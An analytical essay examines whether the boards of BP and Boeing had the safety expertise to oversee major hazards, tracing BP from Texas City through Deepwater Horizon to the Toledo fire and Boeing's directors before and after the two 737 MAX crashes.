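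Manzoni's seat also meant that at least one director heard about Texas City directly. The CSB found that in July 2004 the refinery's leaders presented the head of Refining and Marketing with a plan to rely on people and procedures, wherever possible, instead of buying new equipment. They told him this would save capital but leave staff with a "shrinking margin for human error". Three months later they showed him photographs of workers who had died there. An executive director can pass such information on to the rest of the board, but he would be reporting on problems in his own division, which is a good reason to want expertise among the outside directors too.

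### Missing information or missing knowledge?

The Panel mainly blamed poor assurance, meaning the ways a board checks that its policies are working. It described a "substantial gulf" between how well BP managed process safety and how well the company thought it did. Managers kept writing new standards but had no reliable way to tell whether these made the refineries safer. To close the gulf, the Panel recommended better indicators, outside audits, reports to the board on overdue safety work, and the independent monitor.

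Strong evidence supports this explanation. The safety committee's papers lacked figures for individual refineries, and the most alarming documents stayed at lower levels of the company. Eight days before the explosion, Texas City's managers finished a business plan in which they warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". The committee relied on an annual report, which could not have given directors that warning in time.

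Better information would have helped the board, but it knew more than the CSB thought. The CSB wrote that reports to executives and the board did not mention any of the three major accidents at Texas City in 2004. The Panel's excerpts show that the committee's report on 2003 did mention one of them, the fire in early 2004, which managers attributed to long-standing failings in process safety. The committee therefore knew that BP's largest refinery had suffered a serious fire and that managers did not blame it on a careless worker.

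The CSB's explanation put more weight on knowledge and responsibility. Its best evidence about knowledge concerns managers. BP's vice president for health and safety in refining said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates were improving. These executives had received warnings about the refinery, but they relied on injury rates, which a specialist in process safety should have known were the wrong measure.

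BP's internal auditors reviewed 35 business units in 2004 and found four common weaknesses, including poor safety leadership, badly implemented management systems and weak compliance with rules. The head of Refining and Marketing decided to concentrate on compliance, and his instructions emphasised workers' behaviour. The Chemical Safety Board thought that this oversimplified the problem and allowed process safety to get worse.

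Neither example shows what the outside directors understood. In discussing the board, neither the CSB nor the Panel quoted minutes or testimony in which an outside director misread a warning. The CSB inferred the weakness from the directors' backgrounds and from what went wrong. The inference is reasonable, especially because the committee received injury rates as evidence of safety for so long, but the evidence for it is less direct than the evidence about the company's reporting.

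The examples also suggest that a career in refining is not enough. The executives who were reassured by injury rates were responsible for refineries and presumably knew far more about them than Burgmans did, but they seem to have lacked an understanding of process safety. The CSB was therefore wise to ask for a director with experience of both refining and process safety, since a retired refinery manager might have made the same mistake as a director.

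The case for making one director responsible for safety is weaker. BP already had a committee for it, with a chairman. The CSB did not explain why a named director would have asked better questions than Massey and his colleagues, given the same papers. A named director might have felt more pressure to visit refineries or demand figures, but would still have needed to know which ones to ask for.

The two bodies disagreed most about money. The Panel said it lacked the information to conclude whether BP had deliberately withheld resources from safety to save costs. The CSB concluded that cost-cutting and production pressure from BP's top executives had made Texas City less safe. When the company proposed the 25 percent cut for 2005, the head of the refinery argued that it was too deep and won back less than half of it. He had told his superiors about the plant's condition, so missing information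 does not fully explain the cut. An expert on the board could have explained what such a cut might do to an ageing refinery, but the other directors would still have had to decide that preventing an explosion was worth the money.

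## BP's board after 2007: new safety directors and later accidents

BP agreed to carry out all ten of the Baker Panel's recommendations, but it hired an outside expert to report to the board's safety committee instead of appointing the director the CSB had asked for. Three years later, in April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. BP added a member of the Baker Panel to its board that November, and the CSB closed its recommendation in 2016.

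### The safety committee and its outside expert

BP had begun to change the committee before either report came out. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted that in 2006 BP reconstituted the Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee as the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee (SEEAC). According to BP's *Annual Report and Accounts 2007* (2008), the new committee met eight times in 2007 and ended each meeting with a session without executives. It visited a German refinery in March and Texas City in September. It also received reports from a new group operations risk committee, chaired by the chief executive, on matters such as developing leading and lagging indicators.

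The committee's membership changed less. Massey still chaired it, and Burgmans, the marketing specialist, still sat on it. McKillop, the former head of a drug company, and William Castell, who had run a health-care company, had joined. BP wrote that it had chosen the members for their "operational and international expertise". The board named Douglas Flint as the audit committee's "financial expert", a role that British guidance and the US securities regulator both define, but it named no equivalent expert on the safety committee.

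The expertise came from an adviser, Duane Wilson, a former ConocoPhillips vice president who had served on the Baker Panel. BP appointed him as its independent expert from 1 May 2007 (BP, 2007). Wilson was a chemical engineer who had managed process engineering at Conoco, and BP credited him with expertise in both refining and process safety, the combination the CSB wanted in a director. But he had no vote, and his job was to monitor how BP carried out the Panel's advice at its five US refineries. He reported to the committee's chairman, attended three committee meetings in 2007 and visited Texas City with the committee.

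In his report to the board on 2009, Wilson wrote that the refineries had met virtually all of that year's milestones on schedule but that "much work remains". *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, quotes the report. In 2009, OSHA inspectors recorded 439 wilful violations at Texas City, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). In August 2010 BP agreed to pay a $50.6 million penalty for failing to correct hazards at Texas City that OSHA had already told it to fix.

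Wilson and OSHA could both have been right, because he was measuring progress against BP's plans and the inspectors were looking for remaining hazards. Still, the refinery had serious problems four years after the explosion, even though the board had a specialist's advice on it and the safety committee had visited it. Expert advice to the board was evidently not enough to get those problems fixed quickly.

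### How far the reforms reached into drilling

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well, off the coast of Louisiana, and ignited on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from Transocean. The accident killed 11 workers and injured 17, and the well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months.

BP had always meant to apply the lessons of Texas City beyond its refineries. It designed a new operating management system for the whole company, with stricter rules for identifying and reducing the risk of major accidents. In 2008 the chief executive, Tony Hayward, told shareholders that BP had begun to introduce the system across all its operations. The CSB found that the system reached the Gulf drilling business too late for the Macondo well. BP announced that it was in place in the Gulf by December 2009, but someone in the drilling organisation told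 investigators that they "had just started this year", meaning 2010. By then BP had already planned the well and started drilling it.

The team planning Macondo therefore used a risk method from 2001 that was designed to make drilling more efficient. They treated a risk as an uncertain event that might affect the well's objectives, and recorded effects on cost and schedule as well as safety. They rated an uncontrolled event in the well as a "medium" risk that would cost $1 million to $3 million. At that level, BP's method called for further precautions only "where cost beneficial", and the team proposed none. The CSB noted that the team seem to have been thinking of losing the well, perhaps because of a stuck pipe, rather than of a blowout.

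Other people at BP had identified the danger. In January 2010 the company's Gulf of Mexico business listed blowouts as one of the two greatest major-accident risks in its drilling and put the Deepwater Horizon in the high-risk category. BP had a procedure for studying such risks in detail and showing that they were falling. It didn't do this for the Deepwater Horizon or any other hired rig, although hired rigs accounted for most of its blowout risk. The resulting action plans applied only to rigs that BP owned.

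This is the best evidence that oversight after Texas City was too narrow. Even a director who knew little about the Macondo well could have asked whether the new system covered the rigs BP hired. A director who knew the offshore industry would have been more likely to ask, because oil companies commonly hire both the rig and most of its crew.

### What the committee knew about drilling

By 2010 the board received more regular information than it had before Texas City. After hiring Wilson, BP created a quarterly set of safety figures called the Orange Book, which went to senior executives and the safety committee.

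The new figures had some of the same weaknesses as the old ones. The Orange Book covered exploration and production worldwide. The CSB found that it gave no insight into the condition of the equipment and procedures that prevent a blowout, and that it set no targets for judging the results.

BP's figures for the Gulf were incomplete too. For 2009, the Gulf business reported no major incidents and 11 high-potential incidents, only one of which involved process safety. It reported no numbers for overdue inspections or for completed studies of major-accident risk. The figures also left out kicks, which are unplanned flows of oil or gas into a well that can turn into a blowout if the crew doesn't stop them. Kicks had occurred on several of the Transocean rigs working for BP.

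BP still gave a lot of attention to injury rates. In the 2009 annual report, Hayward told shareholders that the recordable injury rate had improved by 20 percent. At the time of the blowout, executives were visiting the Deepwater Horizon partly to celebrate its excellent injury record. The vice president in charge of drilling in the Gulf had personal targets for cutting costs but none for process safety.

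The CSB argued that committee members without experience of process safety in refining or drilling could be "wholly reliant" on BP's employees to point out gaps in the Orange Book. This is plausible. For example, a drilling engineer would notice the missing count of kicks, but a marketing executive probably would not. However, the CSB did not quote minutes or testimony showing how the directors read the Orange Book. It called the value of an expert director a "legitimate question" and did not claim that one would have prevented the accident.

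### Who was on the board in April 2010

The CSB found that, at the time of the blowout, no independent director had a background in refinery operations and process safety, so BP had not met the terms of the 2007 recommendation. It also found that no independent member of the safety committee at that time had a professional background in offshore drilling relevant to a well like Macondo. The CSB restated its 2007 finding as one about independent directors, which supports the view that it had never meant to include executives such as Manzoni.

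Paul Anderson probably had the most relevant career of the outside directors, but he joined the board on 1 February 2010, only eleven weeks before the blowout. BP described him as a former chief executive of the mining and oil company BHP Billiton and of two American energy companies. He had studied mechanical engineering and had been a director of Baker Hughes, which supplies drilling services. This gave him wide knowledge of the industry, though at the level of a chief executive. Another outside director, Cynthia Carroll, ran the mining company Anglo American. Castell, who chaired the safety committee, came from health care.

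BP's board had executives who knew a lot about drilling. Hayward, a geologist, had run exploration and production before he became chief executive, and Andy Inglis, an engineer, ran it in 2010. But no one on the board both understood drilling in depth and was independent of the managers responsible for it. In 2005, Manzoni had been in a similar position to these executives.

The national commission said much less about the directors. It wrote that a chief executive and board must create a culture in which everyone concentrates on preventing accidents, and it called BP's safety lapses "chronic". It blamed the blowout on management failures at BP, Transocean and the cementing contractor Halliburton, whose staff made decisions that saved time and money without fully appreciating the risks. Its chapter on safety culture contains no finding about the expertise of BP's board.

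The lawyer Ben Heineman criticised this omission in *How the BP Commission Dropped the Ball* (2011), a Harvard Business Review article. He found "barely a word" in the commission's report about the role of the board and senior managers. Heineman thought the board had paid some attention to safety after Texas City, and he asked why that had failed and whether there had been "a plethora of paper and a dearth of reality". Shareholders had already sued BP's directors on the company's behalf, but he thought the case might settle before the public learned much about how the board had worked. His question about the quality of the board's attention matters more than the directors' CVs, but it remains largely unanswered.

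### New directors and the end of the recommendation

Frank Bowman, the retired nuclear-navy admiral who had served on the Baker Panel, joined BP's board less than seven months after the blowout. BP (2010) announced the appointment, effective immediately, in a stock-exchange filing dated 8 November 2010, though the copy on BP's website is dated 7 November. The chairman, Carl-Henric Svanberg, said BP would benefit from Bowman's long experience of safety and his knowledge of the company.

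More technical directors followed. Anderson took over the safety committee from Castell in December 2011, according to Offshore Energy's *BP Welcomes New Board Member (UK)*. Soon afterwards Ann Dowling, a professor of mechanical engineering at Cambridge, joined the committee.

The CSB kept its recommendation for an expert director open through all of this. It closed its recommendation to the board on safety indicators in January 2013 and the one on incident reporting in November 2015, according to *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2025). The expert director recommendation was the last of those to BP's board to close, on 25 May 2016, more than nine years after the CSB issued it.

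The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) classed BP's response as an "acceptable alternative action", meaning that BP had achieved the purpose of the recommendation by other means. The CSB took that purpose to be ensuring that BP's board had both the responsibility and the ability to monitor process safety in the refineries. It gave BP credit for a safety committee that regularly examined leading and lagging indicators, an independent refining expert who advised the committee, and "several directors" with backgrounds relevant to overseeing process safety. It did not name the directors or identify one who had worked in both refinery operations and process safety.

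The CSB made this decision five weeks after its Macondo report of 17 April 2016, which covered much the same measures. In that report the CSB wrote of BP's "resistance" to the recommendation and listed the outside expert and the stronger committee among the things BP had done instead. The two documents are consistent because the Macondo report was about the board of April 2010. By 2016 Bowman, Dowling and others had joined the board, and their appointments are the main difference between the measures BP had taken before the blowout and the ones the CSB accepted.

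The CSB gave no reason for the long wait. Probably, for the first few years, BP had neither appointed the director nor done enough to count as an alternative. The CSB also accepted a broader kind of expertise than it had first requested. Bowman knew a great deal about preventing catastrophes in nuclear reactors, but he had not made his career in refineries.

### Board competence in British and OECD guidance

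While the CSB waited for BP, Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group published similar ideas as general advice in 2009, the year before the blowout. One of its principles is that process safety leadership "requires board level involvement and competence". If a company's board is outside the UK, its most senior UK managers must show this leadership. The group also recommended that "at least one board member should be fully conversant in process safety management".

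This standard is looser than the CSB's. It does not require the expert to have experience in a particular industry or to be a non-executive. Bowman would probably have met it, and perhaps an executive such as Inglis would have too. A company could therefore follow the British advice and still have no independent director who understood its plants.

In its 2012 guidance for chief executives and other senior leaders in hazardous industries, the OECD cited Texas City among the accidents that showed the need for better leadership. It said leaders should "assure their organisation's competence to manage the hazards of its operations" and make sure that experts contributed to commercial decisions, but it did not tell companies to put a specialist on the board. In its report on Macondo, the CSB observed that it is sometimes unclear whether guidance for "senior leadership" applies to outside directors.

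The CSB also used the methane explosion at New Zealand's Pike River coal mine in November 2010 to argue that expertise must match the hazard. The mine owner's chairman had experience of metal mining, but nobody on the six-member board had worked in underground coal mining, where methane is a much greater danger. The official inquiry found that the board didn't know that an insurer's survey had warned of a methane explosion. The board's safety committee had not met for 13 months.

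Pike River is a weaker example of the need for safety expertise than it first appears. A coal-mining expert would have worried more about methane, but any competent director could have objected to the board's most basic failures, which were that it did not obtain the survey and that its safety committee did not meet.

### The committee since 2016 and the Toledo fire

By 2017 BP's safety committee was very different from the one that had overseen Texas City. BP's *Governance report 2017* lists its six members as Alan Boeckmann, Anderson, Bowman, Dowling, Melody Meyer and John Sawers. Boeckmann, who chaired the committee, had run Fluor, an engineering and construction company whose projects include refineries. Meyer had spent her career at Chevron, where she had run part of the exploration and production business. Only Sawers, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, had no background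 in engineering or energy.

The committee, since renamed the safety and sustainability committee, is now one of four on BP's board. Most of the 2017 members have left the board, but Meyer stayed and later chaired the committee.

On 20 September 2022, a release of naphtha, a flammable liquid used in making gasoline, caught fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, and killed two workers. BP operated the refinery, one of the five that the Baker Panel had reviewed and Wilson had monitored.

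In its report on the fire, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) compared it with the disaster at BP's Texas City refinery, which had begun with an overfilled tower. The CSB described Texas City as one of a few accidents that everyone in the chemical industry should know about, as it recalled in 2025. It also advised companies to build systems for learning from past accidents to prevent recurring failures "such as overflow of process vessels".

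The comparison covers what happened in the plant and doesn't show that the directors misunderstood a warning. One fire in 17 years is also weak evidence of how well a board oversees safety, just as a decade without an explosion would be. But the fire does show that a company can repeat a well-known mistake even with experts on its board.

### Too late and too narrow, or not the main problem?

On one reading of this record, BP never properly tried putting expert directors on its board before Deepwater Horizon. The CSB asked for an independent expert on the board in March 2007, but BP appointed an adviser whose job covered only five refineries. The outside director who knew most about the oil industry joined eleven weeks before the blowout, and Bowman joined after it. An expert on drilling could have asked about hired rigs and kicks. If so, BP's experience before 2010 is weak evidence against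 expert directors, because BP did not have the right ones.

The other reading is that BP had enough knowledge and failed to act on it. Its engineers had identified blowouts as a leading risk, and two of the executives on its board had run exploration and production. Hazards remained at Texas City years after the explosion, even though Wilson was helping the board and OSHA was inspecting the refinery. By the time of the Toledo fire, the board had included safety experts for more than a decade. On this view, the harder problems were pressure to cut costs, slow introduction of the new system, and weak control over contractors.

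The first reading explains Deepwater Horizon fairly well, but not Texas City in 2009 or Toledo. The second fits all three, but it is easy to overstate, because executives with targets are poor substitutes for an independent expert and because nobody knows how many accidents the later directors helped prevent. Deepwater Horizon also shows how the two problems can combine. BP's managers knew about the danger of a blowout and did not study it on hired rigs, and an independent director with the right background might have noticed and objected. It is much less certain that the rest of the board would have been willing to delay drilling until BP had done those studies.

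## What Boeing's board asked about the 737 MAX, 2011 to 2019

Boeing's board had no committee for aircraft safety when it approved the 737 MAX in 2011, and it created one only after the second crash, in 2019. BP's board at least had a safety committee that received an annual report on the dangers of the company's plants. The fullest account of what Boeing's directors asked between those years is in *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), which set out the facts to decide whether a suit that shareholders had brought against the directors on the company's behalf could go ahead.

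Zurn, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the facts in the opinion are the shareholders' allegations, which the judge accepted as true for that purpose. The case settled before a trial could test them. The shareholders had obtained more than 44,100 documents from Boeing, so many of the allegations rest on the board's own minutes and emails, but others rest on press reports or the recollections of former employees. Where the documents contained nothing in the directors' favour, Zurn inferred that nothing existed. That is reasonable so early in a case, but a director may have asked a question that nobody wrote down, and Boeing had blacked out parts of some documents.

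### Who was on the board

Zurn wrote that many of the seats were long-term and went to political insiders or executives with financial expertise. The main example was Kenneth Duberstein, a lobbyist and former White House chief of staff. He joined in 1997 from the board of McDonnell Douglas, the aircraft maker that Boeing acquired that year, and stayed until April 2019. By early 2019 his fellow directors included a former US trade representative, a former ambassador to Japan, and the former heads of two insurers, Allstate and Aetna.

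This description is fair but leaves out several directors with relevant experience. Boeing's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2011), sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, lists 12 board nominees for the year the board approved the MAX. James McNerney, the chief executive, and David Calhoun had each run GE Aircraft Engines. John McDonnell had chaired McDonnell Douglas. Linda Cook, a former Shell executive, had an engineering background, and Edmund Giambastiani was a retired admiral who had spent his career in nuclear submarines.

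Zurn repeated a description of McNerney as a "non-engineer with no technical skills whatsoever". McNerney almost certainly learned something about aircraft in his three years running a jet-engine business, but he was also the manager whose plans the board was supposed to check. Dennis Muilenburg, who succeeded him in 2015, was a Boeing engineer. The table lists the directors in early 2019 whose careers had most to do with aircraft or dangerous technology.

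| Director | Joined | Background | Role on the board in early 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Collins | 2007 | Ran Medtronic, a maker of medical devices | Chaired the pay committee |
| David Calhoun | 2009 | Ran GE Aircraft Engines | Lead independent director; chaired the nominating committee |
| Edmund Giambastiani | 2009 | Admiral and nuclear submarine officer | Member of the audit committee |
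| Lawrence Kellner | 2011 | Ran Continental Airlines | Chaired the audit committee |
| Dennis Muilenburg | 2015 | Boeing engineer; ran its defence business | Chairman and chief executive |

Boeing's *Notice of 2019 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2019), dated five days after the second crash, includes a chart of the 13 nominees' skills, with no category for safety. Nine had run a global public company, four had been chief financial officers of large companies, and four had "in-depth aerospace expertise".

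### Five committees, none for aircraft safety

From 2011 to August 2019, the board had standing committees for audit, finance, executive pay, nominations and governance, and classified government work. None of their charters mentioned aircraft safety, and it was not a regular item on the full board's agenda.

The audit committee oversaw risk in general, and each year it reviewed the company's main strategic, operational and compliance risks and reported them to the board. According to Zurn, this review dealt mostly with production and finance, and the committee never mentioned "safety" in connection with the MAX between the start of the plane's development and its grounding in March 2019. In December 2018, seven weeks after the first crash, the chief compliance officer's update to the committee on that year's compliance risks still did not include product safety.

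The directors could assign a risk to a committee when they thought it important. In its 2019 notice, Boeing told shareholders that the audit committee led oversight of cybersecurity and that the board had begun to review key risks such as cybersecurity more often. The same pages describe no similar oversight of the risk of an aircraft crashing.

Managers did give the board presentations on "Go for Zero", a programme that covered workplace injuries in Boeing's factories. Like the injury figures that BP's safety committee received, these presentations did not help directors judge the risk of a catastrophe.

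Engineers and factory managers took safety concerns to an internal Safety Review Board, which was run by middle managers and had no way of reporting to the directors. In the summer of 2018, a longtime manager at the MAX factory in Renton, Washington, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that his "internal warning bells" were going off and that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft. Some such complaints reached senior executives, but Zurn found that none reached the directors.

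The directors were also a long way from the engineers. Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago in 2001, and the shareholders alleged that the purpose was to escape the engineers' influence. Phil Condit, the chief executive at the time, gave a similar but more benign reason, that a headquarters near a main business gets drawn into its daily operations.

At least one director, John Biggs (misspelled "Briggs" in the opinion), observed that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. He chaired the audit committee until he retired in 2011, and it is unclear whether he shared this observation with his colleagues at the time. The shareholders named six US airlines, including Delta, United and Southwest, whose boards had safety committees or similar controls that Boeing's board could have copied.

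### The approval in August 2011

In 2010 Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, announced a fuel-efficient aircraft called the A320neo, which sold well. Boeing could have designed a new aircraft, which might have taken a decade, but it chose to put larger and more efficient engines on the existing 737, which would take about six years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, would need to certify only the changes, and pilots who already flew the 737 would need less training.

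In June 2011, the head of the commercial aircraft business presented the advantages of the 737 MAX to the board, including lower fuel use, lower investment and a faster schedule. The directors approved the project at their August meeting. They asked about the choice of engines, the people in charge, what would happen if the schedule slipped, and the penalties in customers' contracts. Three people who were present said that no director asked how larger engines would affect safety.

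This is one of the less certain facts in the opinion, because it depends on people remembering that nobody asked the question. But it is consistent with the minutes, which list the project's aims as increasing value for customers, keeping market share, staying ahead of Airbus, reducing risk and freeing money for larger aircraft.

The board then gave McNerney full authority to settle the aircraft's specifications, build it and deliver it without coming back for approval. This probably mattered more than the missing question. The board could not have asked about MCAS in August 2011, because the engineers had not yet found the problem it was meant to solve. If the board had asked to see the safety assessment before the first delivery, it would have had another chance to ask questions several years later, when MCAS was part of the design.

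### How one sensor could bring down an aircraft

The larger engines had to sit differently on the wings, so the aircraft tended to pitch its nose too far up. Engineers first tried to correct this by changing the aircraft's shape. When that failed, they added MCAS, software that moved the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down.

MCAS relied on the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle is too steep, the wing stops producing enough lift. In the original design, MCAS acted only if the angle of attack was high and the aircraft was also accelerating sharply upwards or downwards. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing changed the software so that MCAS could also act at low speeds, and a high angle of attack alone was then enough to trigger it.

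The reading came from a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft, where ice, lightning or a bird could damage it. The FAA received more than 216 reports of failures in such sensors between 2004 and 2019. If the sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally. When the pilots pulled the nose back up, MCAS could push it down again.

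Engineers call this a single point of failure, and avoiding it is a basic rule of their profession. Suppose a sensor gives a falsely high reading on one flight in 100,000. Software that relies on that sensor alone will misfire just as often, and a large fleet can fly 100,000 flights within weeks. If the software compares two sensors and switches itself off when they disagree, it will misfire only when both give falsely high readings on the same flight. If the failures were independent, that would happen once in 10 billion flights. They are not fully independent, since ice can affect both sensors at once, but the second sensor still greatly reduces the risk.

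Some of Boeing's engineers saw the problem. In 2013 they proposed adding a feature from the 787 Dreamliner that could detect a false reading, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. In late 2015 an engineer asked whether the aircraft was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures."

Boeing's formal analyses were more reassuring. The safety assessment it sent the FAA in 2014 did not consider that MCAS might act repeatedly, and Boeing concluded that the software was not critical to safety. After later changes to MCAS, Boeing's analysts found that a misfire could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. They assumed a pilot would respond within four seconds, so they rated a dangerous outcome as almost inconceivable. Boeing did not send the FAA a new assessment.

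The pilots were not ready to respond in four seconds because nobody had told them about MCAS. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to train 737 pilots for the MAX on a tablet computer, without expensive simulator sessions, and it persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of its report on pilot training. None of the three main documents for pilots substantively described the software. An alert that should have warned pilots of a faulty reading did not work on at least 80 percent of the aircraft Boeing delivered, including the two that crashed. Boeing learned of this fault in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

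### What a director could have asked

Even without knowing what MCAS was, the directors could have asked which single failures could cause a disaster, as people who work with dangerous technology routinely do. They also had two public warnings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents. In 2014 it found that Boeing had made unfounded claims in its safety assessments of the 787's batteries, which had caught fire, and had not tested the batteries properly. It also concluded that inadequate manuals had contributed to the crash of a Boeing 777 in July 2013 that killed three people. The MAX turned out to have similar weaknesses in its safety assessments and manuals.

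| When | A possible question | What people at Boeing knew, or would soon learn |
|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | How will larger engines change the way the aircraft flies, and when will you report back? | The engines would later make the nose pitch up |
| 2014 | Could our safety assessment of the MAX have the same faults as the one for the 787's batteries? | The assessment ignored repeated activation |
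| 2016 | Which single failures could cause a crash, and how fast must pilots react? | A misfire could be catastrophic after ten seconds |
| 2017 | What have we left out of the pilots' manuals, and why? | The manuals did not explain MCAS |

The board would not necessarily have gotten a true answer by asking. In 2014 a manager could have told it in good faith that MCAS was not critical to safety. By late 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot had told a colleague that the software was "running rampant" in a flight simulator, but probably no one would have volunteered this to a director. The question about reaction times was the most likely to get a true answer, because the ten-second and four-second figures were in Boeing's own analyses. A specialist would have wanted to know where the four seconds came from, while a director without a technical background would more likely have accepted "almost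 inconceivable" without asking more.

### From the first crash to the second

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after it took off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Satellite data show the aircraft rising and falling as the MCAS software repeatedly pushed its nose down. The pilots searched their emergency handbook, which did not mention MCAS.

Muilenburg first wrote to the board about the crash a week later, on 5 November, in a half-page email. He reported that the aircraft's airspeed indicator had been damaged and concluded, "We believe the 737 MAX fleet is safe." Two days later the FAA issued an emergency directive about an "unsafe condition" in which a false sensor reading could repeatedly force the nose down. Muilenburg warned his chief financial officer to make sure the resulting changes to the flight manual did not delay deliveries.

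The FAA had also estimated that, unless the software was corrected, the existing fleet would have a fatal crash caused by MCAS every two to three years on average. Boeing's own analysis gave a consistent result. Assuming crashes occur at random at that rate, the chance of another one in the next 19 weeks was between 11 and 17 percent. Zurn describes no message that gave the directors this estimate, which they could have recognized as alarming without an engineer's help.

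The directors learned more from the Wall Street Journal, which reported on 12 November that Boeing had withheld information about the new system from airlines and pilots. Collins forwarded a news summary to Muilenburg the next day and expected him to brief the board. Calhoun also advised him to write to the directors. Muilenburg did so the same day, called the article "categorically false" and blamed the Lion Air crew. Duberstein's reply to a further message was about publicity ("Press is terrible") and deliveries.

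On 21 November Muilenburg invited the directors to a telephone call on 23 November, the day after Thanksgiving. He told them it was "optional" because many of them had plans with family and friends. The call was the board's first meeting since the crash, and nobody took minutes.

The executives' talking points for the call survive, and they are some of the best evidence that the directors were informed, though not that they used the information well. They include an explanation of MCAS, the role of false sensor data in the crash and a planned software update to limit the aircraft's response to such data, along with assurances that Boeing had not hidden anything and that the head of the FAA considered the aircraft safe. It is uncertain how much of this the executives said. If they covered all of it, the directors on the call knew by late November that a bad reading could make the software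 push the nose down. An expert might then have asked why a safe aircraft needed the update, and whether it should carry passengers in the meantime.

The board next met at its regular meeting on 16 and 17 December. The agenda allotted a total of five minutes to eight "watch items", one of which was factory disruption that was delaying MAX deliveries, another five to a four-page legal memo that covered Lion Air among other matters, and ten to compliance risks. Lion Air was also on a list of "hot topics" for a private session. Boeing blacked out the entire memo before giving it to the shareholders. It may have contained more about the cause of the crash than the other papers did, but directors could not have examined a flight-control system in five minutes.

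In January, Muilenburg wrote one paragraph about the accident in his monthly report. In February, he did not mention it, and told directors that Boeing's shares had reached a record high. On 25 February, after an update from the company's chief lawyer, the board decided to "delay any investigation" until regulators had finished theirs or the directors thought an investigation was appropriate. By then, the Justice Department had opened a criminal inquiry into whether Boeing had deceived the FAA.

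The board's minutes and agendas from November to March contain no discussion of grounding the aircraft. Companies have reasons to delay an internal inquiry after a crash, because it can interfere with the official one and produce documents that claimants use in court. But the directors could have asked whether the aircraft was safe to fly without first establishing who was to blame.

The next day, Boeing (2019) announced that it was nominating Nikki Haley, a former governor and ambassador to the United Nations, to the board. On 10 March, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The pilots followed the emergency procedures that Boeing recommended, but MCAS kept activating and they could not regain control.

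### Arthur Collins's proposal and the new committees

On 12 March Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive and an engineer, told the board that foreign regulators were grounding the MAX because of "public/political pressure", not new facts. The directors did not hold a call about whether Boeing should ground the plane itself until after the FAA grounded it the next day. That evening, three days after the second crash, Muilenburg included safety figures in his monthly report to the board for the first time. They were workplace safety figures for lost workdays, recordable injuries and near misses.

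On 15 March Collins wrote to Calhoun that the board should devote an entire meeting to quality. It would cover the crashes and problems with two other Boeing aircraft, and then how the company built quality into its design, manufacturing and customer training. In a later message he said that at Medtronic, where Calhoun had also been a director, he had begun every board meeting with product quality and safety, before finances, competitors or new products. He thought this had shown everyone in the company what mattered most to its leaders, though he admitted that the effect was hard to measure.

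Collins, a director since 2007, was offering practical knowledge about how a board should oversee a dangerous product, but Zurn records no earlier attempt by him to introduce the practice at Boeing. Even in March 2019, he was careful to add that the board had not lost confidence in management and that he did not believe there was a systemic quality problem. He left the decision to Calhoun and Muilenburg. Muilenburg called the suggestion "good input" and pointed out that he had already added safety data to his reports.

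The board then changed quickly. On 4 April it set up a temporary Committee on Airplane Policies and Processes, chaired by Giambastiani. At its meeting on 28 and 29 April the board spent about two and a quarter hours on the MAX, and for the first time critically examined MCAS, its certification and pilot training. In June Giambastiani proposed that reports from the Safety Review Board should go to the audit committee. On 26 August the directors created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee the design, manufacture and operation of Boeing's aircraft. In September they set up an internal safety organisation through which employees' complaints could reach the board.

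The temporary committee held 18 fact-finding sessions with experts from inside and outside Boeing, and Giambastiani was the only director at more than half of them. This suggests that, even after 346 deaths, the other directors left much of the subject to the colleague with the most technical background. They did not necessarily ignore it, since he could question the experts and brief them afterward.

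Boeing's *Corporate Governance Principles* of August 2019 also list "safety" among the types of experience the board looked for in new directors. The equivalent list in the March notice to shareholders included manufacturing, marketing and public policy, but not safety.

Meanwhile, Calhoun defended the board, telling newspapers that the directors had met "very, very quickly" after the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the aircraft. The shareholders alleged that this was false, and the judge accepted the allegation for the purposes of the motion. In December the board removed Muilenburg as chief executive and replaced him with Calhoun. The MAX stayed on the ground for 20 months, and by 2020 Boeing estimated that the affair had cost it $20 billion, not counting litigation.

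### Was the expertise absent, or present and unused?

The outside directors probably had very little safety expertise, in the sense of knowing how Boeing's own aircraft could crash. Their biographies mention no work on flight controls, certification or accident investigation. Calhoun had run a business that made engines, and Kellner had been chief financial officer and then chief executive of an airline. These jobs would have taught them a good deal about aviation, but not necessarily how to question a safety assessment. Muilenburg, the only engineer from Boeing itself, was the person the others were supposed to be checking. BP's board had the same weakness in 2005 and 2010.

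In a broader sense, the board did have safety expertise. Giambastiani had much the same background as Frank Bowman, the nuclear-navy admiral whom BP recruited after Deepwater Horizon, and Collins knew how to put safety first on a board's agenda. Yet on 21 March, 11 days after the second crash, Giambastiani emailed Muilenburg an article and drew his attention to a comment that pilots should "FLY THE PLANE". Giambastiani, an expert in nuclear submarines, evidently did not see at once that the aircraft was at fault, though one email is not a full record of what he thought.

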